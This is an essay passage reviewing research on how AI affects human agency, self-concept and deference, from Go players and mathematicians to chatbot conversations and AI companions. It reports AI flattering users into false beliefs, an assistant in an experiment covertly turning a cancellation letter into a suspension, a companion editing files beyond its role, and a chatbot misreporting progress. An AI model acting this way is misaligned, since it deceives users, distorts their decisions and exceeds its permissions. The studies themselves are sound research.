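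These accounts describe what defeat meant to two people, and neither man can know how his career would have gone without AlphaGo. There is better evidence of how professional play changed. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to compare more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the alternatives. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made better moves and more often played moves absent from earlier games. These new moves also became more closely associated with good play.

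Some of the improvement may be imitation. For example, professionals began to invade an opponent's corner very early in the game, as AlphaGo often did, although teachers had long discouraged it. A program that scores moves by a computer's standards will give higher scores to players who copy computers. Copying still makes them stronger if the computers are right, but it is weaker evidence that they became more inventive. The data also don't measure how players felt, and someone could play better but enjoy it less.

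Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, offers the history of chess as a reason for hope. People still play the game, although machines have dominated it since the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, also treats professional chess as a model case for the effects of superhuman AI on society. But chess is a favourable case, because professionals earn their living by beating other people in front of spectators who want to watch people play, and no computer can take that role. Translators are less protected, because their clients mostly want the translation, whoever produces it.

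### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians disagree about which of these positions they are in. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. If they are right, mathematicians still have much of their work to do after a machine proves a theorem.

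The medallists' idea of their goal is much older than their defeat by machines. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, argued in 1994, when no machine threatened to replace mathematicians, that they exist to advance human understanding of mathematics. This makes it less likely that the medallists redefined their goal because machines had started to beat them at the old one, although people do protect their self-esteem by caring less about whatever they have lost at. The declaration is still weak evidence about its signatories' sense of agency or self-concept, because it is an argument about the purpose of a profession and they did not set out to report how they felt.

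Levent Alpöge's account of proving the Riemann hypothesis is more personal. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Unlike Lee Sedol, Alpöge shared in the machine's success, and his enjoyment is consistent with the finding that a competent helper can raise people's confidence. But he gave this account within days of succeeding. Neither he nor the medallists completed any measure of agency or self-efficacy before and after AI overtook them, so nobody can calculate an effect size for mathematicians to compare with the d of 0.59.

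### From one lost game to permanent inferiority

Losing a short game is very different from living beside a system that is better at nearly all kinds of thinking. In the Radboud experiment, losers kept their general confidence, perhaps because one visual puzzle mattered little to how they saw themselves. A Go player who loses to a machine can take pride in other abilities. A superintelligence would leave people fewer intellectual abilities to take pride in, although they also value themselves for things like kindness, courage and being a good parent.

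The experiments also differ from that future in that the Radboud researchers invented the results, so participants who lost confidence had no good reason to. Someone who felt less capable than a superintelligence would be right, but the harm would come from drawing further conclusions that don't follow, such as that their own aims no longer matter or that they should give up work they can still do well.

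In the 2020 research, people who believed the machine would keep improving tended to feel threatened, and superintelligent AI would also make that belief harder to dismiss. A person who loses narrowly to a rival can practise and hope to win. If effort depends on that hope, the improvement in performance after a defeat may not occur when nobody expects to catch the opponent.

People might instead stop comparing themselves with machines. Reich and Teeny note that social comparison requires some similarity, which is why few people feel inferior to a forklift that can lift more than they can. A superintelligence might come to seem so different from people that its achievements would not make them feel inferior either. People still play chess although computers play it better, which gives some reason to expect this adaptation.

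Direct contact could make that adaptation harder. Reich and Teeny argue that people see AI as partly human because it can converse and tailor its output to the person. Users might compare themselves with a superintelligence that joked with them and remembered their children's names in a way they don't with a chess engine. A superintelligence could also assess its users, and Gabbiadini (2025) proposes that an algorithm that evaluates workers as data may undermine their view of themselves as people who can make free choices. Researchers could test the effect of conversation by giving people the same superior answers either in a friendly chat or in plain print, and measuring their confidence over several months.

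## Whether talking with AI weakens the line between self and other

Someone who draws a clear line between herself and an AI knows which traits are hers, which ideas she had and which acts she performed. She could lose track of one of these but not the others, so each needs its own measure. For traits, researchers can have people rate their own personality before and after a conversation and see whether the ratings move towards the AI's personality. For ideas, they can record who contributed each one and later test whether people remember correctly. For acts, they can have a machine alter what someone says by a known amount and ask how much the result still feels like the person's own.

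### Whose traits?

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 American adults chat by text with OpenAI's GPT-4o in its default personality. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half to impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The conversations lasted 5 to 15 minutes, with an average of nine.

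Before and after the conversation, participants rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. They added up the gaps between each person's ratings and the chatbot's. Someone who gave herself 60 per cent on a trait for which the chatbot averaged 90 would add 0.3 to her total. The chatbot's average answers correlated at 0.95 with participants' average ratings of it, so they described how it came across to people.

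| | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 4.19 | 3.83 | −0.36 |
| Impersonal topics | 4.55 | 4.38 | −0.16 |

Only the change after personal topics was statistically significant, and it differed significantly from the change after impersonal ones (p = 0.026). Across all 92 people, the average shift towards the chatbot was 0.25, a medium effect relative to how much the shifts varied (d = 0.51). The shift after personal topics was small relative to how much people's initial gaps from the chatbot varied (d = 0.22). On the questionnaire's scale, these participants started about 21 points away from the chatbot on each trait and ended about 19 points away.

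When asked afterwards, 33 of the 46 people who discussed personal topics said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves, which is unsurprising given a shift of two points in a hundred. Their ratings also moved for other reasons. The total change between questionnaires averaged 1.57, about six times the net movement towards the chatbot.

People who talked for longer shifted more, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). They could stop at any time after the first five minutes, so those who liked the chatbot may have both stayed longer and shifted more.

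The participants who discussed personal topics also became more like one another. Li and colleagues compared every possible pair, and the average gap within a pair fell from 5.32 to 5.07, about 5 per cent. Some convergence is expected when everyone moves towards the same point. The statistical test overstates the certainty of the result because it treats the 1,035 pairs as separate observations, although they come from only 46 people.

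Participants who shifted more also enjoyed the conversation more. In Li and colleagues' statistical model, a feeling of having shared thoughts and feelings with the chatbot explained most of this link. Because they measured enjoyment only after the conversation, enjoyment may equally have caused the shift. They recommend that chatbots tell users about the chatbot's personality and how it might influence them. They also propose giving chatbots traits that lead users to align with them, to improve the user's experience. A company that followed only the second suggestion would have a commercial reason to change how its customers see themselves.

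The experiment can't show how long the shift lasts, because participants completed the second questionnaire straight after a single conversation. It also tested only one chatbot personality. If GPT-4o's profile was mostly flattering, any pleasant chat that made people think better of themselves would look like a move towards the chatbot. Giving two groups chatbots with opposite traits would separate the two effects.

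No one in the experiment talked to a human partner. Li and colleagues modeled their experiment on earlier research, which found that two people's self-concepts also converge after one conversation, so the effect may be no stronger with AI. But millions of people talk to the same AI model, far more than the few dozen a talkative friend influences.

Becoming more like someone is also different from confusing oneself with them. The people who shifted most were, if anything, better at judging the chatbot's traits. The experiment therefore shows a small change in self-concept, but it doesn't show whether the line between self and other weakened. Researchers could test that by waiting a week, then showing participants a mixture of their own ratings and the chatbot's and asking which were whose.

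### Whose ideas?

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on ideas. They gave 184 people in Britain and the United States eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants came up with five ideas of a few words each and later wrote a sentence explaining each one. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. When they used the chatbot for ideas, they had to paste in its words and could edit them only by deleting, so the researchers knew where every idea came from.

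About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on one, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than 10 per cent had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives the error rates that the researchers estimated:

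| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Wrong about the idea | Wrong about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| AI | Participant | 62.3% | 21.0% |
| Participant | AI | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| AI | AI | 20.7% | 10.8% |

When people had put the AI's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own most of the time, so their answers about whose idea it was were less accurate than a coin toss. Their average confidence in these answers was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves. They were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

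Zindulka and colleagues explain the errors through source memory, the memory of where an idea or text came from. According to the leading theory, people infer a memory's origin from clues such as what they saw, how they felt and how much mental effort they recall making, rather than from a label stored with the memory. Someone who develops a chatbot's idea in her own sentence will remember the effort of writing, and can mistake it for the effort of having the idea.

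The design may have encouraged this mistake. Participants saw the sentences again but not the ideas, so they may have worked out who wrote each sentence and assumed that the idea came from the same source. That assumption is correct only when one source supplied both, which fits the pattern in the table. If they did rely on it, they remembered less about the ideas than their 79 per cent accuracy in the all-AI condition suggests.

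Earlier research on group brainstorming found that people also claim each other's ideas without realising it. This experiment had no condition in which participants worked with another person, so it can't show that AI causes more confusion than a colleague would. A colleague, however, may remember who thought of what and object. People can also check whose idea it was in chat logs if they keep them, but participants had none.

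These errors are about where an idea came from, and someone can forget that and still judge the idea well. They matter more when the source affects how far to trust the idea. For example, a manager who remembers a chatbot's suggestion of a supplier as her own won't think to ask whether anything had led the chatbot to favour that company.

### Whose acts?

AI can also speak or act in a person's name, as it does in 24 of the 102 papers reviewed in *AI-Mediated Self*. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou discuss a common standard that AI assistants shouldn't surprise their users, who should recognise what the assistant does as something they would or could have done themselves. The better an assistant meets this standard, the less its users can rely on a sense of strangeness to notice that an act wasn't theirs.

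*Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) presents a prototype that could test this. In virtual reality, the user controls an avatar and discusses a moral dilemma with a computer-generated character. A language model rewrites what the user says, and the avatar speaks the new version in a copy of the user's voice. In the planned experiment, the avatar will have either the cloned voice or a robotic one. It will repeat the user's argument, improve on it or reach the opposite conclusion, and users will rate how much they felt in control and how much they felt like the author of what the avatar said.

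The most telling case will be when the rewritten speech reaches the opposite conclusion from the person's own. If people accept more authorship of that speech in the cloned voice than in the robotic one, then hearing it in a voice like theirs is enough to make them accept as their own a view they have just argued against. They may instead disown it and blame the AI. There are no results yet. The rewritten speech takes about 11.6 seconds to arrive, and Zhang and colleagues worry that such a delay could make the avatar feel like an outside machine.

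Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who took part in the first human trial of a brain implant that gave advice. The device monitored the brain for activity thought to precede a seizure and alerted the patient by sight or sound, so that they could act to prevent it. The paper, *Embodiment and Estrangement*, deals with two opposite experiences: embodiment, in which a device comes to feel like part of the person, and estrangement, in which people feel like strangers to themselves.

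*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with one participant over six years. Its title describes the merger as a way of becoming oneself, the reverse of what people usually fear. But relief might produce the same feeling. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes a woman named Leggett, who had had epilepsy since birth and received a seizure-predicting implant at 49. Reliable warnings would give someone in her position control over daily life that she had never had. That could feel like becoming oneself without any merger, for example if the warnings came from a trained dog.

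The implants are also a limited guide to AI that acts for people, because they only gave warnings and the patients decided how to respond. The devices had one narrow task and could not argue with anyone. The interviews offer some evidence on whether people can absorb a machine's signals into their sense of who they are, but much less on whether they would feel responsible for something the machine did.

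### The case for letting the boundary move

On the extended-mind view, a shift in the boundary between self and other is not harmful in itself. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers set out this view in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. To find a museum, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman called Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. If her recalling the address is part of her mind at work, then so is his looking it up, even though part of the process happens on paper.

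If the extended-mind view is right, the mind never had a fixed boundary for AI to weaken. In 2025, Clark applied this view to generative AI, treating it as a new case of the long-standing human habit of building thinking systems out of brains and tools. Schiller and colleagues recall Plato's story of King Thamus, who objected that writing would make people dependent on an outside aid and give them only reminders in place of memory. Hardly anyone now thinks that writing threatens what it means to be human, and much of what people call knowledge would be impossible without it. Schiller and colleagues also defend a relational view of the self, on which people's interests and preferences develop through their dealings with parents, friends and colleagues, so no finished self exists before those influences.

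This view makes the experiments look far less alarming. Most people can't trace most of what they know to a particular teacher or book, and they are no worse off for it. They also pick up traits from their friends. Professional Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, and few of them could say exactly which of their ideas came from the programs. A person who refused to use any idea she couldn't prove was hers would hardly be able to think. Anyone who objects to AI on these grounds has to identify some harm beyond the fact that the line between self and other has moved.

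### A notebook with somebody else's aims

Otto's notebook doesn't steer him toward particular places, but an app can. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) retells a variation by the philosopher Robert Clowes in which "Cloud-Otto" keeps his favourite places in New York in an app. The company introduces a subscription and stops storing personal preferences in the free version, which now recommends popular tourist spots. Cloud-Otto doesn't know this, so he visits them believing he is returning to places he loves.

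His trust in the app helped make it part of his mind, but it also leaves him defenceless. If he checked every entry against another source, the app would be an ordinary tool and the change would do him little harm. The closer a tool comes to meeting the conditions for an extended mind, the more its owner can harm the user by pursuing other aims through it.

A defender of the view can fairly reply that brains are open to interference too, and that people think together with spouses and colleagues who have aims of their own. The view even gives a reason to take Cloud-Otto's case more seriously. If the app is part of his mind, altering it is closer to injuring him than to changing a product, which explains why the company wronged him. But the reply also means that nobody can use the view to reassure themselves about a particular AI until they know whose aims that AI serves.

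A tool's abilities matter as well as its aims, because a chatbot interprets what its user tells it, while a notebook only stores it. The philosopher Eleanor Byrne uses the term "narrative deference" for cases in which one person takes authority over the story of another's important experiences, and Osler applies the idea to chatbots. Users may defer to a chatbot because it seems both like a person who has listened to them and like an impartial machine that knows more than they do. Suppose a man asks a chatbot why his marriage failed and retells its explanation to his friends in his own words. If the results of Zindulka and colleagues apply to such cases, he could soon remember the explanation as his own insight. Any error in it would then be harder to correct than if he remembered that it came from a machine.

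Osler also raises the opposite worry, that users may have too much control. An old friend will question a flattering story, but a sycophantic chatbot tends to confirm it. The user then believes that a second mind has checked the story, when the chatbot has mostly repeated his own view. In extreme cases, people can develop delusions during long conversations and lose the reality they share with others.

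Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept many of these dangers but draw a different conclusion. They argue that AI already shapes what people notice and which options they consider before conscious thought begins, so treating it as an outside agent to be controlled comes too late. They think developers should design the person and the AI as one system in which each constrains the other. The person would keep responsibility for goals and value judgements, while the AI would contribute abilities such as pattern recognition and large-scale calculation. They warn that without such a structure people may lose skills and surrender their judgement to the AI.

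They also answer the objection that people and AI are too unequal for real coordination, pointing out that people often coordinate well when they contribute different things. But a difference in contribution is easier to manage than a difference in ability so large that one side can't check the other. A patient and a surgeon coordinate well partly because other surgeons can judge the operation. If nobody could judge the AI's contribution, the person couldn't effectively constrain the AI, as mutual constraint requires.

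Their proposed way of measuring this coupling has the same weakness. One of their proposals is mutual information, which measures how much knowing either one's decisions helps to predict the other's. Its value is the same in both directions, so a person who thought each decision through with the AI could score as high as one who merely obeyed it. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their framework.

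Even they want people to keep track of where ideas came from. They ask for systems that show their sources and express uncertainty, and they say that human control depends on actively preserving cognitive boundaries. This puts them close to their critics. A person can treat an AI as part of their thinking and still know which part it is, just as someone can rely on a hearing aid and know when the battery might be the problem.

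### Companions that feel like somebody else

Closeness to an AI doesn't always blur the boundary between self and other. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of them as romantic partners. The companions ran on general-purpose models, to which the women had added features such as long-term memory, tools and timers that activated the model when nobody was talking to it. Although the women had put a lot of themselves into their companions, they described something close to the opposite of feeling that the companions were part of them.

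One woman had mentioned in passing to her AI companion a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, the companion looked up the school's website without being asked, which moved her deeply. She knew she had programmed the wake-up, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". Another woman said she knew AI had no consciousness, yet her companion felt like a being with a soul. Both women experienced the system as someone else even though they understood how it worked.

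They then made their companions more separate from themselves. One created a file for her companion's wishes, including those it might never be able to fulfil. The woman with the school memory spent a long time connecting an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals and keep the letters private from her. She was reluctant to give it a camera, even one that stored everything on her own computer, partly because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner.

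Feng and colleagues also examined the code of 12 publicly available systems and found a likely source of this impression. The code gives the model occasions to act, such as when a timer goes off, and lets it choose what to do. In one companion program, the software saves a note about the interval even if the model chooses to rest, and the model reads the note later. It can then talk about its afternoon as if it had a day of its own. Developers can therefore make a companion seem more like a separate person, whatever is going on inside it.

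The researchers found the women through public posts about customised companions and chose those with lasting relationships, so the interviews can't show how common the experience is. They do show that intimacy with AI doesn't always lead to merging. The result may depend largely on the type of contact. A writing assistant's words end up in the user's own document, whereas a companion has a name, sends messages and sometimes disagrees.

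An AI can influence people even when they feel it is someone else. After one woman's AI companion complained that her instructions were too controlling, she deleted much of the text that told it how to behave. She knew the suggestion wasn't hers, and regarded the change as a joint decision with an independent partner. In the personality experiment, people could judge the chatbot's traits accurately and still move towards them. A test of whether users can tell themselves apart from an AI would miss both kinds of influence.

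Another woman saw her AI companion as a separate being but still limited what it could do. When it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she changed its permissions so that it could read files but no longer edit them.

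## How people hand their judgement over to AI

A person can know which ideas came from an AI and still let it decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website to estimate how often this puts people's beliefs, values or actions at risk. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

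### False beliefs, borrowed values and actions that don't fit

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. "Situationally" refers to how someone fares within their circumstances. A prisoner, for example, has few options but can still understand his situation and act on what matters to him.

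In one example, a woman has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might instead give her accurate facts but pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or she might know the facts and want to save the forest, but ask the AI to write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment misstates her position, her action doesn't reflect her beliefs and values, even though the AI hasn't changed them.

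A chat transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. They compare it to the position of doctors, who could disempower patients because they control access to medicines and shape what patients understand about their illnesses. Whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves.

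### How often it happens

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely. A privacy tool called Clio then grouped similar conversations and summarised them, using illustrative phrases instead of users' exact words, so the researchers could study the patterns without reading people's chats.

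In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of the person's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would pass it for every conversation that a person had rated none, mild or moderate. The rates that Anthropic gives in its summary of the research are therefore approximate:

| Rated severe | Rate | Per million conversations |
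|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 770 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 480 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | 170 |
| User's vulnerability | 1 in 300 | 3,300 |
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 | 830 |
| Dependence on the AI | 1 in 2,500 | 400 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 | 260 |

Moderate ratings were more common than severe ones for all three kinds of distortion. About 1 conversation in 113 had moderate potential to distort actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

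These figures are per conversation, and one person may have many. Someone who talks to a chatbot three times a day has about 1,100 conversations a year. At the average rate, nearly one of those would have severe potential to distort their beliefs. But the risk depends heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations, the figure was below 1 per cent.

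The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 480 of every million conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 180 of every million. They found no cases of distorted value judgements. These are probably undercounts, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

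### Masters and scripts

Sharma and colleagues call it "authority projection" when users treat the AI as a superior whose guidance is final. Most often, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor and sought its direction on careers and relationships. In more extreme cases, they called it "Master", asked its permission for routine decisions and described themselves as its servants.

Some of these conversations were role-play, in which a user can call a chatbot "Master" without obeying it in daily life. The rating model also wrongly flagged conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master". The ratings may therefore overstate how many people submitted to Claude. But among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual harm were more common when authority projection was stronger.

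Complete scripting is a more ordinary way to hand over judgement. Users asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote the message, including emojis, and advised them to wait three or four hours before sending it. They appeared to send it with few or no changes, then came back for the next one. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges. Scripting was the most common way Claude could distort people's actions, and personal relationships were the most common subject.

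In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached and then expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Many of the messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel. People have a motive to disown words that failed, so their regret doesn't prove that the messages conflicted with their values when they sent them. But people whose scripted messages were well received have little reason to ask whether the words sounded like them. Most people who adopted false beliefs, some of them delusions of persecution, kept believing them.

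### Why users approve

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but the increase was too gradual for those releases alone to explain it.

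Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so people sent fewer complaints about them and personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. That would raise the measured rate even if nobody used Claude differently.

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to conversations in general. Their approval fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but this is partly because regret counted as one of those signs. When users had adopted false beliefs, their approval stayed above average.

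People may have given this approval because they were flattered, or because they wanted someone else to decide. Flattery more likely explains the false beliefs, because Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought. A wish to defer is a more plausible explanation for the scripts and moral verdicts. Users nearly always asked for the verdicts outright, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency.

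Even a sincere wish to defer may not last. Researchers could test this by randomly giving users either a direct verdict or help working out their own view. They would then ask users, right away and again months later, which they would choose next time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't show this, because each user rated only the conversation they had.

High approval also matters because companies use human feedback to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. They used 360 invented conversations designed to lead Claude to take over from the user. Picking the answers with the highest scores made little difference to how often Claude took over. The scores therefore did not discourage this behaviour, though they did not favour it as strongly as users' approval would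 suggest.

### Accepting answers without checking them

Experiments can show whether people check what an AI tells them, which records of conversations with Claude can't. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone gives a tool part of a task, such as the arithmetic, but still does the reasoning.

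Participants in one experiment attempted seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

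In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone.

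The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some of them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot followed it:

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
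| Experiment 2: 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

If people deferred to AI sensibly, the gap between the two columns would be large. It was 13 percentage points or less except when people received payment and feedback, which widened it to about 35. Even then, they followed most of the wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did better when the chatbot was wrong.

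Someone who followed a wrong answer may still have checked it, because the chatbot's errors were ones people tend to make anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that people failed to check. In the first experiment, people rejected only 20 per cent of the wrong answers they received, so when the chatbot was wrong they were right at most 20 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. If the two groups were otherwise equally good at the puzzles, the chatbot misled more than half of those who would have been right without it. This estimate is rough, because people who enjoy thinking hard consulted the chatbot less.

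The participants' trust may still have been reasonable. They had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong so often, and without feedback they had no easy way to find out. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. The participants' extra confidence is harder to defend, because it rose whether or not the chatbot's answers justified it. AI advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

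An AI can also change what people do after they have made up their minds. For *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) ran an experiment in which 360 people managed an imaginary investment in a start-up and wrote a letter with an AI assistant urging others to invest. When the main backer withdrew money, all the participants chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant followed a script, and it gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change.

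Of these 60 people, 45 sent the suspension letter, and 11 of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Like the person in the forest example, these 11 acted through a text that contradicted their position. The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend. The altered letter can't explain all these changes of mind, because 26 of the 60 people who received the correct letter also ended up preferring suspension.

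People who received the altered letter were no more likely than those who received the correct one to feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds. When the assistant instead questioned the decision openly, fewer people sent a letter (47 to 60 per cent, compared with 88 per cent when it simply complied), but every letter they sent was a cancellation. The participants had no real money at stake, so they had less reason to read carefully. They could ask for changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves.

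### When deferring is reasonable

Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether it leaves a person with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't their own or actions that don't fit their values. They don't regard it as harmful in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority.

Patients who follow a good doctor's advice usually do better on all three counts than those who rely on their own guesses. Patients also have reasons to trust a doctor besides the doctor's word, such as medical licensing and the chance of a second opinion. Mathematicians who accept Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis have a similar reason, because the Lean community ran independent programs that checked every step. Deference is riskier when the adviser's confidence is the only evidence that the advice is good, as it was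 for most of Shaw and Nave's participants.

No program can check whether someone should leave her husband, but she can still examine the reasons an AI gives for its advice. People do this to some extent. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI, cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. It also cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Weighing reasons doesn't protect people from bad advice that an AI argues well.

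*Who's in Charge?* doesn't apply its own test of deference consistently. It rates a conversation as having severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, which are faults in the AI. But it rates the potential to distort value judgements or actions as severe if the user systematically left moral judgements or many decisions to Claude. The rates for value judgements and actions therefore include heavy deference even when Claude's advice was excellent and suited the user's values.

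The definition can also err in the opposite direction, by missing a loss of agency. If a man's AI understands his values perfectly and makes every decision for him, his beliefs are true and his actions fit what he cares about. He isn't disempowered under this definition, because it concerns outcomes rather than abilities. Yet he has little agency, because he no longer forms his own aims. Someone who values agency only for its results might not mind, but anyone who thinks that making decisions is part of living one's own life would say he had lost something important. He would also struggle to notice if the AI's understanding of him became less accurate.

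Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, because a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on it. Reasoning is such a skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained, whereas calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not reduced what students retained. The paper attributes the difference to students' ability to hand the reasoning itself to generative AI.

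Losing such skills can also make deference less reasonable over time. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. A doctor who can catch the AI's mistakes may have good reason to rely on it, but that reason weakens if she loses the ability.

### People who feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day say they feel more in control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* studied 51 participants in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. Twelve also gave follow-up interviews. Google funded the research and employs several of its authors.

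The participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, by which the researchers mean a feeling of being able to shape one's life, not only to control a single action. Some got through tasks faster, thought more clearly, managed their emotions better, or dealt more confidently with people and institutions. One father in Singapore had known nothing about support services for his autistic son. After using AI to learn about them, he could judge whether clinicians were worth their fees, and he said, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control."

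The benefits people felt they got from AI mattered more to them than its mistakes. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with bigger things, including recognising spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult.

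A much larger sample also suggests that most users stay in charge. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. An AI model judged that the person led and Claude assisted in 72 per cent of them. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21 per cent of conversations about trivial tasks, but in only 13 per cent of those with the highest stakes.

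These ratings should also be treated with caution. Shao and colleagues refined their instructions to the rating model until it agreed with people on ten sample conversations for each measure, but checked it on those same conversations. A person can also lead a conversation while handing over a decision. Someone who tells Claude to write a message to her boyfriend, rejects two drafts and sends the third has directed the work, but she may have let Claude decide what to say.

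Reported gains and observed deference can therefore both be real. Most conversations carry little risk, so most users may gain from AI while a minority hand over too much. The same person can gain in one part of life and defer in another, as when someone leaves her emails to AI and spends the time saved on work she cares about. People can also feel more capable than they are. Participants described how they felt and what they believed AI had done for them, but the researchers didn't test their abilities and warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken skills people will need later.

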